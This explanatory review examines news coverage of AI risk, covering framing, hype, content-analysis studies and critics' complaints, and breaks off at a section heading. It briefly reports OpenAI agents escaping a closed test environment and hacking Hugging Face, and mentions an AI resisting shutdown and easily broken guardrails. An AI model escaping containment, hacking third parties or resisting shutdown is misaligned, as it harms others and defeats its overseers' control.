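# News coverage of AI risk: its quality, how journalists learn the subject, and what the public thinks

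## What is coverage of AI risk, and how can its quality be judged?

Coverage of AI risk is the reporting and commentary that news outlets publish about the harms artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. It includes local stories about a data centre's electricity use as well as columns about the end of humanity. Some of its writers have AI as their beat, or regular subject, while others usually cover politics or business and write about AI for a day. News reports are one of the main ways adults learn about new technologies, according to CNTI's *Briefing #1* (2025), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, so mistakes in them can reach many people.

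### The kinds of AI risk

Some harms from AI are already here, including job losses and biased automated decisions. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, also use so much power that people fear higher electricity bills, and this has led some to oppose new projects. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

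In misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do damage and uses AI to help. In September 2026 the news site Digital Journal ran AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), an explainer on whether AI could kill everyone, alongside a report that China and Iran were among the countries that had used AI to aid spying. The spying report's source was Anthropic, a leading AI company. The graver cases researchers worry about are biological weapons and attacks on power grids.

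Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. In a small case reported in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) called this a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. The most extreme risk is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

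Reporters often blur different kinds of AI risk together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, some of which start with a malicious person and some with a machine. The difference matters because the remedies differ. If an agent breaks into a website on a criminal's orders, the obvious remedy is to control who may use it, but if it does so unasked, the problem lies in how the company built and tested it.

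### Frame, agenda setting and hype

A story's frame is its angle, meaning the aspects it stresses and the kind of problem it presents. A reporter can present the same data centre as a threat to household bills or as a move in an economic race with China without changing any facts. CNTI's review distinguishes two broad narratives in the research on AI news. "AI-in-general" stories present the technology as an inevitable force and focus on the future and economic competition. "AI-in-particular" stories cover a specific current use and the people it affects, and they tend to be more measured. CNTI therefore advises newsrooms to put current uses first. That is sensible advice for a story about facial recognition, but an editor who followed it strictly would struggle to cover the risk of extinction, because that risk concerns the future and AI in general.

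Agenda setting is the public's tendency to judge a subject important because the news covers it heavily. The communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw described the effect in 1972. It influences what people think about more than what they conclude, so a hundred sceptical articles on AI extinction could still make the subject seem more important. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) made roughly this point about that week's news. The columnist wrote, without giving measurements, that most media had not joined the doomsayers but that the volume of coverage had fed a sense of crisis.

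Hype is coverage that overstates what a technology can do or soon will do. Frightening stories can overstate as much as hopeful ones about cures and productivity, though people usually associate hype with the hopeful ones. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. A warning that helps sales may still be correct, and a critic who calls a story hype is making a claim about what AI can do.

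### Five meanings of "bad coverage"

Researchers have no agreed measure of good reporting on AI. CNTI looked at two dozen studies, which track topics, tone and sources, and listed what makes reporting "high-quality" among the questions that need more work. People who call the coverage bad may be making any of five complaints.

*Factual error* is the plainest fault: a story contains a checkable statement that was false on the day it appeared. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody on the planet. Any outlet that wrote that made a factual error. But many stories that month reported that particular researchers believed AI could kill everyone, and what odds they gave. Those reports were accurate whether or not the researchers were right. A forecast is hard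 to call a factual error until its date has passed.

A story is *shallow* when it passes on a claim and leaves out the reasons for it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that his argument was more specific than that summary suggested. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake. Forlini saw the problem in Coxon's own post, which cited no incidents or documents. When a source gives few reasons, a reporter has to ask for them.

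*Slant* means favouring one side through the choice of words or of people to quote, and a story can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research that found very few critical voices in the AI coverage of Canada's established news outlets. The most likely cause, which CNTI names, is that journalists rely on sources with money at stake and often lack the technical knowledge to question them.

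*Wrong proportion* concerns the balance between subjects across an outlet's output over weeks, or across the press as a whole, rather than in any single article. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and from AI in war. Counting articles cannot settle this kind of complaint. If half of all AI stories dealt with extinction, whether a reader found that reasonable would depend on how likely they thought extinction was.

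The last complaint is *failure to state uncertainty*. Some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%. Axios explained that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside interpret it like an aeroplane's failure rate. A story that prints only the number misinforms readers even though the quotation is accurate. Reassuring stories have the same fault when they report that "experts see no danger" although experts disagree or do not know.

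A story can deserve some of these complaints and not others. Suppose a newspaper runs the invented headline "AI has one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity, says top scientist". The scientist did give that figure in an interview, but she called it a guess that might be ten times too high and spent half an hour explaining how she arrived at it. The reporter printed only the number and a reply from a colleague who thinks the danger is remote. The story contains no factual error, because she did give the figure. The colleague's reply keeps it from being badly slanted, though readers who see only the headline get one side. The story is shallow, because readers can't tell why she is worried or why the colleague is not. It also omits her uncertainty. That was the easiest fault to avoid, because it would have taken only one more clause, whereas explaining the reasons would have taken several paragraphs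 and a reporter who understood them. Judging whether the paper covered the risk in proportion would require knowing what else it printed that month.

### How AI risk became general news

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met behind closed doors in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety. The organiser, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute, then published an open letter. Its signatories thought it timely to research how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, according to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The technology site CNET reported the news under the headline *Artificial Intelligence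 Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015).

Popular Science responded to that headline and one from the BBC with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called the BBC's headline a falsehood. It also complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter they were covering, and that reporters kept repeating remarks by Musk and Hawking, who are not AI researchers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to that letter, told the magazine that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He worried more about systems that reach a goal in a way nobody foresaw. The magazine's example of a nearer problem was a mortgage lender's software that digs too far into an applicant's private data.

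Popular Science had reason to criticize CNET and the BBC, which had turned a mild document into an alarm without calling the people who wrote it. CNET's article was less reckless than its headline, though, because Statt's opening sentence put the dangerous machine decades away. Popular Science also got the proportions wrong. The research document that came with the letter did discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When Musk announced $10 million for AI safety research, to be administered by the institute, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the question. Selman had also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, but by September 2026 Axios was describing AI that speeds up AI research itself. The magazine's criticism of CNET's and the BBC's methods has held up better than its confidence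 that there was little to report.

AI became a subject for every news desk after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to CNTI's review, the number of articles had been rising since the mid-2010s and kept rising through 2023. Lichtenberg recalls that the mood in the first months after the release was mostly astonishment.

A single sentence put the question of extinction from AI on front pages. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement was deliberately short because, as the *Columbia Journalism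 Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) explained, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a long list of remedies would dilute the message. Reporters therefore received a claim without reasons, and those who wanted to write a story with depth had to find the reasons themselves.

The sentence was a call for governments and others to include AI among their priorities, and it made no comparison of how large the dangers are. The campaigners' own press office was the first to exaggerate it, though newspapers often get the blame for this. The headline of Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The next morning *The Times* of London wrote that experts feared "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic", as quoted in a round-up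 of the front pages by Guernsey Press (2023). On the front of the *Daily Mail*, Allen's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* used the phrase "as bad as nuclear war".

Some outlets did well on the test of slant. BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* included the view of Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the signatories and dismissed such prophecies as overblown. CJR quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who saw the statement as a way for AI companies to distract from their own data theft and energy use.

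It is harder to say whether the statement got the coverage it deserved. CNN (2023) complained in its media newsletter that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline", and that some had no article about it on their homepages. In Britain it led *The Times*, the *Daily Mail* and the *i*, while other papers led with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. Both accounts can be true, because a story can lead several front pages and still be one item among many a day later. CNN wanted more than front-page placement; it wanted coverage with the urgency it thought newsrooms had lacked in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

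In early 2025 several newspaper columnists began telling general readers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, might be only a few years away. Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 then put extinction at the top of the news, and Forlini thought it might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. Two weeks later, in the *Irish Times* media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) still found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

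## What do systematic studies of the news find?

To describe news coverage of AI as a whole, researchers use content analysis, in which they sample news items and sort them by fixed rules to count topics, tone or sources. Sampling matters because a critic can pick a dozen articles that make the press look obsessed with killer robots, or a dozen that make it look as if it just reprints company announcements. The counts mainly help assess the complaints about slant and proportion. They suggest that, up to late 2024, the press wrote mostly about business and current uses, grew warier of AI after ChatGPT's release, and gave existential risk a small share of its attention.

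### How a content analysis works

The outlets and dates that researchers choose limit what they can find. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three influential American dailies, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, from July 2021 to June 2022. That period ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and we can learn little about local television from three elite papers.

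The number of articles a study finds also depends on how broadly it searches. Vicsek and colleagues used a newspaper database that labels articles by subject, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, counted every story that mentioned AI at all. These made up about 10% of the output of more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. Many of the stories that mentioned AI presumably had little to do with it.

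A strict search, by contrast, can miss relevant articles. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and warned that this may miss later articles that mention only ChatGPT or large language models. Search words can also have other meanings. For *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of headlines in four languages, researchers at the University of Málaga had to exclude the French verb "ai" and remove headlines in which "bard" meant Shakespeare rather than Google's chatbot.

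The researchers then write a codebook, the list of questions that coders answer about every article. Vicsek and colleagues had 40 variables, including whether an article mentioned benefits or costs of AI, whom it quoted, and whether it dealt with the past, present or future. Coders recorded a benefit or cost whether the article presented it as certain or merely possible, unless the article called it unlikely, so "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI might destroy jobs" counted the same. This rule is reasonable for measuring tone, but researchers can't use the resulting data to find out whether reporters state uncertainty.

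Finally the researchers check that the coders agree, because a count is worth little if it depends on who did the counting. Raw agreement is misleading, since two people who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 articles, decide whether each one is mainly about risk, and agree on 80. If each coder answers "yes" for half the articles, they would agree on about 50 by chance, 25 on "yes" and 25 on "no". Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Many researchers want a kappa closer to 0.8, so these two would probably tighten their rules.

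The correction matters most for rare topics, such as extinction. If each coder marks only 10 of the 100 articles as being about extinction, and they never pick the same one, they still agree on the 80 articles that both marked "no". They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Reporting only "80% agreement" would hide that the coders had not agreed on a single extinction story. Vicsek and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of coders. Their three graduate students generally scored above 0.80.

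Three students can closely read 208 articles but not 40,000, so for large samples researchers now often give the codebook to a language model and test its answers against a smaller set of articles that people have coded by hand. They measure the model's performance by its recall, the share of true cases it finds, and its precision, the share of the cases it flags that are true. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

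### Coverage before ChatGPT

The older studies mostly describe favorable coverage. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 of them and found that the volume of AI news had grown strongly, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, drew on that review and on British and Canadian research to conclude that reporting tended to follow industry sources and often took their claims at face value. He noted that many computer scientists had the opposite impression and complained privately about relentless negativity.

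The British figures come from a 2018 study that J. Scott Brennen led at the institute. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Of the different sources the articles used, 33% came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures measure who prompted the stories more than how reporters judged the subject, since a journalist can write a hostile article about a product launch. But Brennen's team also read the articles more closely and thought they built up an expectation that AI could solve nearly any problem.

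In Canada, the Shaping AI project studied newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed some of the journalists. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) reported that the coverage closely matched business and government interests. It praised what AI would do in future and paid little attention to the public money behind it, although the federal government had committed more than $1 billion. A few computer scientists dominated the coverage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, was named nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions, and social scientists hardly appeared.

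The count of names is strong evidence that the newspapers relied on a small circle of people, but the label "pro-AI" is less certain. Dandurand and colleagues regarded Bengio as an advocate with a stake in the technology's success. In 2023, after their sample ended, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to some AI development and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. The researchers interpreted the letter as another way of promoting AI, in its "responsible" form, and objected that it drew attention away from existing harms. Another team might have reclassified Bengio as a critic, and the same reliance on a few famous scientists would then look like a bias towards optimism in 2019 and towards alarm in 2023.

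### Hype, caution and the effect of ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, examined 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites over the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more central to the articles, and writers linked AI more closely with danger.

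Headlines changed in the same direction. The Málaga researchers compared 1,682 of them from ten European and American newspapers, again over the six months on either side of the launch. The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409, positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. The researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force outside human control. It rose by 61% in regional papers but fell by 7% in national ones. That split needs a second study before anyone relies on it, because the nine headline features in the index may not measure one underlying thing. They scored 0.587 on a test of this, and researchers usually look for 0.7 or more. A headline is also the part of an article most likely to be exaggerated, as CNET's was in 2015.

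Two recent studies provide evidence against the idea that journalists hyped AI. Vicsek and colleagues counted coverage as hype only if it used language about revolutions and breakthroughs and the number of articles also rose. They found mostly caution in the three dailies they studied, even though the year they examined came before ChatGPT. The papers wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. This fits the British and Canadian findings about sources, and suggests that including one sceptical source makes an article's tone somewhat less positive.

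Their definition of hype covers only hopeful exaggeration, though, so an article that wildly overstated the chance of human extinction would not have counted. A finding of "less hype" therefore doesn't show whether the press is scaremongering.

In the other study, João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen looked at *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article, they found fascination with systems like ChatGPT alongside a good deal of tension and doubt. The three newspapers shared a sense of "open-ended technological inevitability", the assumption that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, though nobody knows how. All three often compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate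 change.

Magalhães meant this as criticism. He argued that journalists who present AI as inevitable serve the interests of the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. His objection would apply to alarming articles as much as to enthusiastic ones. An article that says superintelligence is coming and may kill us leaves out the possibility that governments or voters will prevent it, and so does one that says it is coming and will cure cancer.

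Over a longer period the change in tone looks small. Paluch ran 14,752 American articles from 2018 to 2024 through software that scores emotional words. The tone became slightly more negative, while talk about the future became more positive, especially in politically centrist outlets. Both can be true because an article can describe present trouble in gloomy words and still treat AI as an opportunity. Paluch found no overall drop in tone after ChatGPT, which seems to contradict the two studies of the launch. But those studies compared six months on either side of the release, while he compared one, and in December 2022 much of the press was still trying out the chatbot.

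The newest large study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), used language models to infer the moral of each of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It found a "cautionary bias" in the North American articles. "Bias" here means a difference from other regions. That difference doesn't establish which region's level of caution is right, and Chinese and Indian papers might be too relaxed.

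### How much of the coverage concerns existential risk?

Only a small part of news coverage of AI discussed its risks, at least until October 2024. The best figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a worldwide database of online news, for 41 terms and found links to about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 onwards. They kept only national news outlets, to exclude company blogs, and then only those with a usable rating of political leaning, which left 163,314 links. Most of these were paywalled or dead, so the final sample was 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

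The language model GPT-4o then picked out the 16,312 articles, about 38% of the sample, that reported any negative effect of AI. It summarised each harm and assigned it to a category. An article could report several harms, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, deception in elections | 50.6% |
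| Legal and rights-related | breaches of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, appearing in roughly 7% of the articles that reported harms and under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which set of articles it refers to.

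The ranking is less exact than the table suggests. Allaham and colleagues started with twelve categories but dropped six that GPT-4o could not recognise reliably, so existential risk ranked fifth among only the six that remained. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,060 harms, with an alpha of 0.97, but the model's F1 score against their answers was only 0.60 across all the categories. In some of the six remaining categories, more than a third of the harms the model flagged belonged elsewhere, according to the human coders. Many of these mistakes were near misses, and the researchers judged that about 15% of the sample was plainly miscategorised. The results are accurate enough to show that job losses got far more attention than extinction, but not that extinction got less than content safety, which was only one percentage point ahead.

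The results also depend on how the categories were defined. Instructions for building a biological weapon counted as a content safety problem, although many researchers see engineered diseases as one of the more likely causes of catastrophe. But the existential category included wars and cyber conflicts that follow from a loss of control, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in each, and least often in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) but mentioned environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Environmental harm would probably appear more often everywhere now that data centres have become a local political fight.

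*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, compares six countries in more detail. It uses the same database and period, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Of its 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, 12,385 reported harms. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these harms into the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better than in the other study, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a test sample of 300, probably in part because it had fewer categories to choose from.

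Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the largest category in South Africa, at 44.6% of the articles, and in the United States, at 37.3%. Deliberate misuse of AI was the largest in Britain, Australia, India and Israel, with shares between 34.5% and 38.6%. Extinction falls under a broader category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which made up 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. That category also includes AI that is not capable or robust enough for its job, so these figures don't show that a fifth of the coverage is about out-of-control AI.

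Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones, but the two sides meant different things by bias. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini drew the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match.

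Coverage of safety was similarly divided. Left-wing outlets focused on flaws in AI systems, such as guardrails that users can easily break, while right-wing outlets focused on AI powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction. Only 5.8% of the American articles, fewer than 500, came from right-wing outlets, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the pattern. Still, the pattern agrees with the 27-country figures, and it means that up to 2024 a conservative American reader was somewhat more likely than a progressive one to encounter the extinction argument in the news.

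The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks news reports of AI incidents, where a system has caused harm, and hazards, where it could have. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts these reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and finds that some themes have gained a share of the reports while others have lost ground. The OECD also notes that incidents get more attention than they did a few years ago but make up a smaller share of all AI news, a finding that both sides of the argument about proportion can use.

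### Why the findings seem to conflict

These studies variously describe the press as uncritical, cautious, increasingly anxious and increasingly optimistic. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team examined.

The dates of the coverage explain much of the difference in findings. The 30 studies in Brause's review and the Canadian project mainly covered years when AI news was about research grants and new products. Ryazanov and colleagues studied the months when ChatGPT reached the public and prominent scientists began to talk about catastrophe. But the date can't be the whole explanation, because Vicsek and colleagues found cautious coverage from before ChatGPT existed.

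Their choice of newspapers probably accounts for some of that. The *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal* can afford reporters who know technology well, and including smaller papers that run company announcements nearly unchanged would shift the average in the other direction. Coverage also varies by country. Nielsen cites a comparison of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022 in which the debates followed each nation's priorities, and Piper and Pearman also found regional differences.

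The topic researchers search for can largely determine the tone they find. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) is a hand-coded study of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. Its coders rated 47% of the articles positive and 32% neutral, although AI coverage had supposedly turned gloomy well before then. Articles about a company adopting a new tool usually include a manager who is pleased with it. A search for articles on AI and elections in the same newspapers would very likely have produced a different result.

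Results depend just as much on what the coders count. An article about a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays might quote two happy doctors and end with a sentence on patient privacy. A study of tone would classify it as positive, a study of sources would find no critic in it, and Allaham and colleagues would include it among the articles that report a harm. Coverage in the same newspapers can therefore be mostly positive even if 38% of articles report harms. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from six German print outlets and found that people dominated, although critics often complain that editors illustrate AI with humanoid robots.

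### Accuracy and depth

None of these counts measures whether the stories were accurate. Suppose two articles about existential risk have a negative tone and quote the same computer scientist. One explains why she thinks an AI system might resist being switched off and gives the best reply to her, while the other misquotes her. A coder using an ordinary codebook would record the two articles as identical.

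Measuring accuracy requires checking claims one by one. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which covered articles on all subjects, did this by hand for 200 of them, looking for fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. A detector had labelled half of the 200 as written by AI. The check found at least one invented claim in 41% of those articles and in 5% of the others. Nobody appears to have published a similar check of stories about AI risk. One would be worth doing, and it would catch the misquotation in the example above. For a forecast that AI will escape human control within five years, a checker could establish at most whether the scientist said it and whether her colleagues agree.

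Depth is harder still to measure, because the coder has to judge it. Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, looked at 104 articles in two leading Brazilian newspapers, *O Globo* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, and called the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion. But Magalhães and Smit found that three papers, including *Folha*, took a more nuanced and critical approach than they had been led to expect. The samples may have differed, or Ranieri may have had higher standards. Coders could narrow the gap by answering plainer questions, such as whether the article gives at least one reason for the danger it reports and whether it mentions that experts disagree. Two coders could answer these and compute a kappa to measure their agreement.

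The autumn of 2026 is the other large gap. Academic studies are slow to appear, and Vicsek and colleagues published their analysis of coverage from 2021 and 2022 in January 2026. There seems to be no systematic count yet of the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the accounts that exist come from people who have taken a side. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, described the American network news of 14 September for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias. All three evening programmes led with the danger of AI. He accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" and thought that CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. His judgment of the tone covers one evening and was not checked by a second coder, but the order of the stories is easy to verify. The 7% figure comes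 from a sample that ended almost two years before these broadcasts.

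## Why do critics on opposite sides call the coverage shallow?

Critics of AI coverage disagree about whether the press trusts AI companies too much or refuses to take them seriously, and about whether it should publish more or fewer articles on extinction. Nearly all of them call the coverage shallow, partly because each side believes better reporting would prove it right. Their complaints fall into four types.

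### Reporters repeat what companies tell them

AI companies profit when people overrate AI. Reporters often lack the time or knowledge to test a company's claims about its product, so they repeat them, and readers end up thinking the product does more than it does. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who thinks reporters who work this way become a "PR machine". The media researcher Felix Simon made much the same point in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*.

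*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), makes the most detailed case. It draws on more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorts their mistakes into four groups. A December 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a program that graded homework, contained all four kinds.

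Four of the pitfalls are flawed comparisons between people and machines. The *Times* wrote that AI was starting to "take over" classroom tasks such as grading, which made a tool sound like an independent worker. Pictures of humanoid robots have a similar effect. CNN used one to illustrate an article about software that finds patterns in financial data.

Six more are exaggerated, false or untestable claims. The *Times* reported that studies showed machine-learning systems could raise pupils' results even more than human tutors do, but the study it cited never mentions machine learning. The newspaper also wrote that the program taught itself to score, when it actually compared pupils' answers with correct ones that someone had entered.

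Two pitfalls concern sources with something to sell. The *Times* took terms such as "auto-grade" from the company's publicity. A 2021 *Financial Times* article on exam-supervision software was worse, because it quoted almost nobody except the software's makers.

The last six pitfalls concern limitations that an article omits or plays down. The *Times* mentioned privacy in passing and then let the developer reassure readers. In an article on medical diagnosis, CNN waited until near the end to include an expert's comment that the real story was how shoddily researchers evaluate AI. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the AI as Normal Technology post that introduced the checklist, notes that Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

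The checklist is good evidence that respected newsrooms make these mistakes, though it doesn't measure how often. The British and Canadian studies of sources also suggest this. The charge that the press is too cheerful is weaker, since several of the newer counts found cautious coverage. Victoria Nash, who directs the Oxford Internet Institute, thought positive stories were missing, according to Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025).

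A better reply is that a company's claim may be true. The checklist cites a *Times* article from February 2021 as an example of unjustified prediction because it said that clumsy chatbots would eventually become truly conversational. Kapoor and Narayanan called this speculation, and the article gave no evidence for it. Two months after they published the checklist, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The checklist also counts it as a mistake to imply that AI systems might soon act without human supervision. A reporter who still followed that advice in 2026 could not have described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These critics are right that reporters should check what companies say, but checking a claim is different from assuming that it is false.

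### Reporters sensationalise extinction

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, thinks the press is too frightened of AI. She argued in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that outlets publish too many alarming stories because they attract more readers. She also said that most of the warnings come from two overlapping movements that reporters seldom mention, so readers mistake the views of a small, well-funded network for neutral scientific judgment.

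Her evidence that fear attracts readers is a few popular articles. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a 2023 *Times* article about an unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot was one of the most-read in the paper's history. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Only the *Guardian* example compares a frightening article with a hopeful one, and neither example shows why editors published the articles. Extinction made up a small share of the coverage up to late 2024, so if editors did favor stories that raised fear of it, they did so only to a limited extent.

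The movements she meant are rationality and effective altruism. The rationality movement formed around the online forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and tries to teach people to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many people in both movements regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Weiss-Blatt credited three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to that threat. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

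Those are fair questions, and reporters should put them to the other side too. Nick Clegg, for example, argued for focusing on current problems rather than speculative ones while he was a senior executive at Meta, which builds AI. But readers can't learn from the answers whether the warning is correct. Weiss-Blatt called the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes", then said that their validity hardly mattered any more because the movements were upholding a shared storyline. Readers who want to know whether to worry need to hear those objections to the scenarios explained.

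The other reply is that the alarm comes from the researchers, so an article that accurately reports their fears will be frightening without exaggerating. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the company heads (Goudarzi, 2023).

Weiss-Blatt could answer that the movements influenced these people too. She quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he was right, reporters should not assume that each executive reached these concerns independently. The executives may still have found the arguments convincing because they are good.

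### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

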